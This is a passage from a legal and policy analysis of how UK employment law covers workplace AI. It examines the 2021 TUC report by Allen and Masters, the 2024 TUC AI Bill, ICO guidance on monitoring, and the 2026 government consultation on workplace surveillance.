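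Their warning that *all* processing at work could become lawful is overstated. Both grounds require the processing to be necessary, and an employer relying on legitimate interests must also weigh them against the worker's rights. An employer with a lawful basis must still process data fairly and transparently. The more realistic danger is that employers decide these questions in their own favour without being challenged.

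The choice of legal basis also affects whether a worker can object to the processing. Article 21 gives workers a right to object when the basis is legitimate interests, and the employer must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Workers have no such right when the basis is the contract, so employers have a reason to prefer that basis.

In October 2023 the ICO made it much harder to defend using the employment contract as the lawful basis for monitoring. Its guidance *Data protection and monitoring workers* (2023) says that an employer should rely on the contract only if monitoring is necessary to meet the employer's own contractual obligations, and that such cases are hard to imagine. An employer cannot use this basis for video surveillance meant to improve productivity, even if the contract provides for it. Legitimate interests are a more flexible basis, but may be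 unsuitable if workers would not expect the monitoring or would probably object to it.

The ICO also gives an example close to Case Study C. An employer discovers that a few remote workers started later than they recorded, and begins collecting automatic webcam images. The ICO considers this likely to break the law, because the employer could have checked when people logged on and asked them about any discrepancies. Photographing workers every ten minutes without any particular suspicion would be even harder to justify. The guidance covers gig workers as well as employees.

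### Case Study D: the sick note the system missed

In the fourth case study, a long-standing employee has had many absences because of stress, some unauthorised, and is on a final written warning. Her attendance has since been excellent, and the warning is about to expire when she has another unavoidable absence, covered by a fit note from her doctor. The automated absence system fails to process the note and sends her an invitation to a dismissal hearing. The manager relies on the system and dismisses her.

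Allen and Masters think the dismissal would probably be unfair, because the absence was authorised and it was unreasonable to rely on a false record. This reasoning leaves out the test that tribunals usually apply to misconduct, from *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), which asks whether the employer genuinely believed that the employee was guilty, had reasonable grounds for the belief and had carried out a reasonable investigation. Tribunals judge the employer on what it knew or should have discovered at the time, so a dismissal based on a mistake can be fair.

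The employee should still win on most versions of the facts. She had sent in a fit note, so her employer had the evidence even if the manager did not. With her job at stake, a reasonable manager would have asked why she was absent and whether she had a note. If she mentioned the note and the manager preferred the computer record, she would win easily. The employer's position would be stronger if she had said nothing at the hearing and the system had no history of errors. Even then, she could produce the note on appeal, and an employer that upheld the dismissal after seeing it could hardly claim a reasonable belief.

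Allen and Masters add that the dismissal would also be unfair if the system were too opaque to understand, but they cite no decision to that effect. There is a strong argument that the procedure would be unfair, because an employee cannot answer an accusation that nobody can explain. A tribunal would still ask what grounds the manager had for trusting the system's result.

In 2021 employees generally needed two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, and in December 2026 they still do. From 1 January 2027, the Employment Rights Act 2025 reduces this period to six months. The change addresses much of Allen and Masters's objection that two years is a long time to go without protection, but gig workers who are not employees will still be unable to claim.

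### A claim for inaccurate data

People without unfair dismissal rights can rely on Article 5(1)(d) of the UK GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate, but they cannot enforce it in the Employment Tribunal. Recommendation 2 would create a new claim there for any worker who suffers a detriment, including dismissal, because of inaccurate data, regardless of length of service or employment status.

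The employee in Case Study D would benefit mainly because the manager's state of mind would no longer matter. She would have to prove that the record was wrong and led to her dismissal. A courier in Manjang's position might also benefit if he could prove that a failed photo check was wrong.

The proposal works best for facts that can be checked. It is much harder to say when a prediction is "inaccurate". If software rates an employee as 70% likely to resign and she stays, the rating may still have been a reasonable estimate. The recommendation mentions only inaccurate data, but Allen and Masters extend the claim to any "other data breach" in their explanation. Parliament would have to choose between the two versions, because the wider one would bring much of data protection law into the tribunal.

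### Human review and a person in the room

Recommendation 11 would give workers a right to human review of every high-risk decision. Allen and Masters propose to do this by amending section 14, which they misread. The proposal would still fill a gap, because it would cover decisions in which a manager had played some part.

Recommendation 12 would let people insist on dealing with a person from the start, so a job applicant or someone facing redundancy could ask for a human to interview and mark them. Allen and Masters argue that decisions about people's working lives need empathy, and that some older and disabled people find technology hard to use. Allen and Masters do not discuss what this would cost an employer with thousands of applicants. By October 2026 California had required human oversight of workplace discipline and dismissal, according to Employment Law & Settlement Agreement Solicitors'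 *AI Disciplinary Decisions* (2026).

Human involvement in a decision may achieve little. In Case Study D, the employee had a hearing before a manager, who still dismissed her because the system had found that she broke the rules. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a reviewer should understand the system's limits, see the original facts, consider any new evidence and have authority to change the result. A reviewer who followed this guidance would have found the employee's fit note. Spot checks do not count as human review, and the employer must normally respond within a month.

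The new Articles 22A to 22D might cause this employer difficulty however it explains the decision. If it argues that the manager made the decision herself, a tribunal can examine how poorly she investigated. If she merely approved the system's result, there was no meaningful human involvement, so the decision would be solely automated. It would probably also be based partly on health data, which the law allows only under the stricter conditions. The employee would have to pursue that breach in the ordinary courts or complain to the ICO.

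Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence of AI systems flagging workers for discipline without reasonable cause. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee called the law "patchy and confused" and recommended a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Allen and Masters had advised the TUC in 2021 to seek changes to existing statutes instead, because they doubted Parliament would find time for a large new Bill.

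### How much force does the guidance have?

In Recommendation 9, Allen and Masters called for a statutory code explaining Article 8, the two disputed lawful bases and the exceptions to Articles 21 and 22. They wanted employers who ignored it to face civil or even criminal liability.

The ICO's 2023 monitoring guidance covers many of these issues but is not a statutory code. It uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for what the ICO expects, and an employer need not follow a "should" if it can show that it complies with the law in another way. The ICO's guidance on automated decisions has even less weight for now, because it was published as a draft on 31 March 2026. The consultation on it closed on 29 May.

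Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). In October the ICO was still collecting evidence for the code, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

The code will not carry the penalties that Allen and Masters proposed. The minister Ian Murray told a parliamentary committee in April that it would be non-binding, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026). Under section 127 of the Data Protection Act 2018, breaking a statutory code does not in itself make anyone liable, but courts and tribunals must take it into account where it is relevant. An employee dismissed on the basis of a faulty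 record could therefore use the code as evidence of the checks her employer should have made.

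## Collective rights and the report's influence on TUC policy

An employee who challenges a biased score or a faulty record usually has only her own data. She may be able to show that the software treated her badly, but not that it treats part-time or older staff badly as a group. Her employer has everyone's data and can compare groups at any time. Allen and Masters think much of the harm from workplace AI comes from this imbalance of power, and their last five recommendations rely on unions and workforces acting together to reduce that imbalance.

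### Sharing the employer's data

Recommendation 13 would give workers a right to "data reciprocity". They could collect the data they generate, combine it across the workforce and use it for their own purposes, as employers already do. Under recommendation 14, unions would gather and analyse members' data, because they can train officials and bring in data scientists.

Allen and Masters use pay as an example. Employers with 250 or more staff must publish figures on the gap between men's and women's pay, but the figures are too general to show whether a particular woman is underpaid. Shared data would also help when an employer chooses people for redundancy by their performance scores. If a union pooled its members' scores and found that part-time staff scored lowest in every department, it would have evidence that no employee could produce alone.

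The practical argument is stronger than the legal one. Allen and Masters write that employees own workplace data "to a very significant degree", but data protection law gives people rights over their personal data, not ownership of it. They also suggest that employers should have to give workers a reciprocal right in order to obtain consent to use data. This condition would change little, because employers can rarely rely on consent.

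A direct right to the data would work better, and the TUC's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024) contains one. Under clause 38, a union could ask for the data about its members that an employer uses, or plans to use, for AI decisions. Employers would probably object to the cost, the loss of commercial secrets and the intrusion on colleagues' privacy. The clause deals best with privacy. The employer must remove names unless members agree otherwise in writing, although this does little to hide people's identities in a team of four. Any member can also opt out, and a request can go back no more than 52 weeks.

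The clause limits the cost to employers by requiring them to supply only what is reasonably practicable. It has no exception for confidential business information, although existing union law has one that could serve as a model. Section 181 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 requires employers to give recognised unions the information they need for collective bargaining. Section 182 exempts information that the employer received in confidence or whose release would substantially injure the business.

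In Recommendation 15, Allen and Masters say unions should seek to bring data protection claims on workers' behalf. Article 80 of the UK GDPR lets some non-profit bodies do this for people who have authorised them. Workers would then not have to sue alone in the ordinary courts. But the body must have objectives in the public interest and be active in protecting people's data rights, and a union that exists to serve its members may not qualify.

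### Consultation before the software arrives

A union that learns about a system before the employer starts using it may be able to prevent the harm. In Case Study D, a union representative might have asked what happens when the absence system fails to process a fit note.

Section 181 helps only where the employer already recognises a union. In conclusion 14, Allen and Masters call for both consultation and a right to collective bargaining over AI, but in recommendation 16 they ask only for a duty to consult unions about high-risk systems. The recommendation includes no timetable, penalty or provision for workplaces without a union.

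Employers could also use software against unions. The Worker Experience Report described algorithms in the United States that identify job applicants likely to become union activists and predict which sites might unionise. Allen and Masters conclude that UK law gives adequate protection here. An employer may not refuse someone a job because of union membership, even if an agency or software company does the recruiting, and an employee dismissed for union activity can claim from the first day of employment. But claimants generally have to prove the employer's reason. An applicant whom a program has flagged as a likely activist may never learn of the prediction, so she may struggle to prove her claim even if the rules are adequate.

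### The right to disconnect and ethical principles

Recommendation 10, a right to disconnect, has less to do with AI. The law limits working hours and guarantees rest breaks, but Allen and Masters found no positive right to be free of messages from managers and colleagues outside work. They propose that employers work out "communication free" time with their staff, with an exception for necessary contact. They accept that arrangements would vary by job, seniority and sector. An employer with customers in several time zones would probably want a broad exception, and the value of the right would depend on who decides which contact is necessary.

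The TUC later defended the right as protection against AI making work more intense. That argument applies to a courier whose app keeps offering shifts, but the TUC Bill gives the main right only to employees, and most couriers are not employees.

In Recommendation 17, "Technology Managing People" calls on unions to write ethical principles for high-risk systems at work, because so many competing codes existed. The principles would not bind employers but could give union negotiators a common starting point.

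### The manifesto and Mick Whitley's Bill

The TUC published a manifesto, *Dignity at work and the AI revolution*, in the same month as the legal report. It set out values for technology at work, which partly met recommendation 17. It also proposed a statutory duty to consult unions and workers before introducing new technologies, according to the TUC's *Written Evidence by the Trades Union Congress (HRW0055)* (2023). That goes further than recommendation 16, which covers only high-risk systems and mentions only unions.

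The TUC already supported consultation before Allen and Masters wrote their report. In 2018, its general secretary, Frances O'Grady, called on employers to agree monitoring policies with their workforces, as ITV News reported in *Workers fear increased monitoring by employers according to new TUC research*. The 2019 Congress motion called for legislation. Before the legal report came out, the TUC also set up a taskforce alongside the Worker Experience Report. The taskforce's aims included collective bargaining over technology and data, according to Personnel Today's *Taskforce launched to address punitive use of AI in staff monitoring*.

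Allen and Masters's influence is easier to see in the legal detail. On 17 May 2023 the Labour MP Mick Whitley introduced a Private Member's Bill on AI and workers' rights. His speech, recorded in Hansard as *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers' Rights)* (2023), drew on the manifesto and did not mention Allen and Masters. Yet the Bill would have declared discriminatory data processing "always unlawful", given workers a tribunal claim over inaccurate data, reversed the burden of proof and made equality audits compulsory. These provisions match the report's recommendations 2, 3, 4 and 7, in places almost word for word, and probably reached the Bill through the manifesto.

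Whitley was "realistic about [the Bill's] chances of becoming law" and hoped mainly to start a conversation. The Bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended that October, before its second reading.

The best evidence of the report's influence comes from the TUC. In *The AI Bill project*, its account of how the 2024 Bill came about, the TUC credits Allen and Masters with identifying the gaps in the law: poor transparency, weak protection from discriminatory algorithms, unequal power over data and too little consultation. The TUC also names Whitley's Bill as an inspiration.

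In September 2023 the TUC launched a taskforce with the AI Law Consultancy and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, and Allen and Masters drafted the Bill. An advisory committee commented on successive versions at three meetings. Its members came from unions, universities, the technology trade body techUK, the personnel managers' institute CIPD and several political parties. The TUC published the Bill on 18 April 2024 and said that the policy was its own, so committee members did not necessarily support it.

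### Why a new statute?

In 2021 Allen and Masters advised the TUC against making a new AI statute its main aim. They pointed out that the pandemic had worsened a shortage of parliamentary time, that existing law could already give workers some protection, and that British employment law had usually been added to as new problems arose. They hoped to use an Employment Bill that the government had promised in December 2019, but the government never introduced it.

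Three years later they drafted a Bill of 52 clauses. The background to its explanatory notes cites the 2021 report but does not mention this advice, and the TUC's account of the project does not explain the change. When it launched the Bill, the TUC argued that the UK had no AI laws and no plans for any soon, that the EU had just passed its AI Act, and that employers needed certainty. These arguments support legislating but do not show why a new statute had become a better option than amendments.

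The reversal is smaller than it looks, because in 2021 Allen and Masters advised against a general law on AI, whereas the TUC Bill covers only employment and makes many of its changes by amending existing Acts. They also accepted that a new Bill could be a good tactic for getting public attention, and left the decision to the TUC.

### What the Bill kept and dropped

| 2021 recommendation | What the 2024 Bill does |
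|---|---|
| Explanations and AI registers (1) | Keeps both, where "reasonably practicable" |
| Tribunal claim over inaccurate data (2) | Drops it, but protects employees from dismissal through unfair reliance on AI |
| Discriminatory data processing always unlawful (3) | Drops it |
| Reversed burden of proof (4) | Keeps it, with a new defence for employers |
| Tribunal claims against the whole value chain (5) | Narrows it to employers and their agents |
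| Equality audits (7) | Replaces them with yearly AI risk assessments |
| Right to disconnect (10) | Keeps it for employees; protects other workers only from retaliation |
| Human review (11) | Keeps it, where "reasonably practicable" |
| Right to deal with a person from the start (12) | Drops it |
| Data reciprocity and union data-gathering (13, 14) | Narrows them to a union's right to members' data |
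| Unions as data subjects' representatives (15) | Drops it |
| Duty to consult unions (16) | Keeps it and adds elected representatives where there is no union |

The words "reasonably practicable" matter most for explanations, because they allow unexplained decisions, which were a red line in 2021. The Bill's notes describe a man who has never seen an advert for a nursing job because an AI tool chose who would see it. The employer need not explain this to him because the tool analysed more than a million users. The example is Case Study A with the sexes reversed.

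Other parts of the Bill go further than the report. Clause 21 would ban employers from using emotion recognition to anyone's detriment in high-risk decisions, which might have helped the disabled applicant in Case Study B. Clause 33 would make a dismissal automatically unfair, from the first day of employment, if the main reason was unfair reliance on AI. The employer would have to prove that its reliance was fair. Clause 33 would not protect workers who are not employees, although recommendation 2 was meant to protect them too.

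### The defence for employers who audit

Under clause 29, an employer accused of discriminating through AI must prove that neither the software nor the people using it discriminated. If it cannot, it can still avoid liability if it did not create or modify the system, audited the system for discrimination at each stage of the value chain before using it for high-risk decisions, and had safeguards in place afterwards. Those safeguards must include monitored steps to stop staff using the system in a discriminatory way.

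The defence gives employers a strong reason to test the software they buy, but it can leave a victim of discrimination without a remedy. In one of the notes' examples, a woman complains that software keeps putting her on inferior projects because of her sex. Her employer, which bought the software, audited it and assesses its effects every year, wins even though it cannot explain the results. She would be better off without the Bill if she could prove her case under existing law, where an audit is not in itself a defence.

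Clause 29 still lets a worker sue others in the value chain, but only under parts of the Equality Act that do not deal with work. None of those parts seems to cover a supplier that dealt only with her employer.

The first condition could also discourage employers from improving the software. An employer that corrected a bias would have modified the software, and so would apparently lose the defence. The audit condition is difficult to meet because the value chain begins with the collection of training data, which few buyers can inspect. Clause 40 requires tribunals to take account of certification by an approved body, and smaller employers would probably have to depend on such certification.

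### The case against the Bill

The Conservative government preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. Its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles, including fairness and transparency, for regulators to apply in their own fields. At first, they would have no legal duty to do so. Clause 41 of the TUC Bill adopts much the same principles, adds equality and makes them compulsory for regulators dealing with AI in employment.

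The government's approach had some merit, since the ICO, for example, could publish its 2023 guidance on monitoring without a new Act. But the TUC wanted a duty to consult and a new type of tribunal claim, neither of which a regulator can create.

Employers could reasonably complain about the Bill's breadth. Its notes treat a supermarket's system for setting shifts by footfall and weather as high-risk. The supermarket would have to assess the system, consult staff at least a month before using it and repeat both steps every year. Clause 46 would let ministers exempt businesses with fewer than ten employees from several duties, but not from the duty in clause 39 to consult union or elected representatives.

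The Bill's drafting needed more work, although the TUC called it "ready to go". Several limits on compensation are blank. The clause on disconnecting defines "agreed working hours" but bans contact outside "normal working hours". The tribunal claim for failure to consult refers to two existing sections on redundancy instead of the new duty. Parliamentary drafters could correct these mistakes fairly easily, but the gap in the audit defence is a policy choice.

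### Labour's pledge and the 2026 consultation

Labour came to power in July 2024 having promised to make employers consult and negotiate before introducing surveillance technology. The Employment Rights Act 2025 does not contain that duty, as Osborne Clarke's *Workplace surveillance technologies* confirms. The Act also omits a right to disconnect, a union right to data and the 2021 proposals on explanation and human review.

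The government returned to the promise in a consultation that ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026) offers three options:

- a statutory code of practice, with guidance to support it;
- a legal duty to consult and negotiate with unions or elected representatives;
- guidance with no statutory force.

Ministers expressed no settled preference and said they might do nothing if the evidence showed no clear problem. This was a retreat from the pledge, which had treated consultation and negotiation as the minimum.

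The duty to consult and negotiate is closest to recommendation 16. Employers would have to seek agreement but could go ahead without it, as they can when consulting on redundancies. The government worries that this model suits single events, while employers often introduce monitoring software through pilots and updates. It also fears that small firms lack the staff to consult properly and that delays could put employers off useful technology. Limiting the duty to high-risk systems and significant changes, which the consultation suggests as possible triggers, would address much of this objection.

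A statutory code would be quicker to introduce but weaker. If an employee won an unfair dismissal claim and her employer had unreasonably ignored the code, the tribunal could adjust her compensation by up to 25%. She could not sue over a breach of the code alone. Gig workers would benefit less, because they can bring fewer kinds of claim.

Allen and Masters's calls for statutory guidance therefore reappear in part, and the eight principles of good practice include human oversight, accuracy and fairness. None of the options includes data reciprocity, a union right to data, a right to disconnect or a reversed burden of proof. The consultation is about monitoring workers, so the job adverts and applicant scoring in Case Studies A and B seem to fall outside it. The resemblance to the 2021 report is weak evidence of influence, because the TUC had wanted agreement on monitoring since at least 2018.

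The TUC's *Make Work Pay* response of 28 September quotes Labour's pledge in full and argues that employers still introduce monitoring without proper consultation. It cites a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, in which more than 70% had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions on technology. The survey is six years old and covers only one union's members, so it cannot show how common the problem is now. The government's evidence is also uncertain, with estimates of how many employers use monitoring technology ranging from 20% to 85%. Ministers have promised to publish a response after analysing the submissions. A duty to consult and negotiate would then need primary legislation, so it would take longer to introduce than either alternative.
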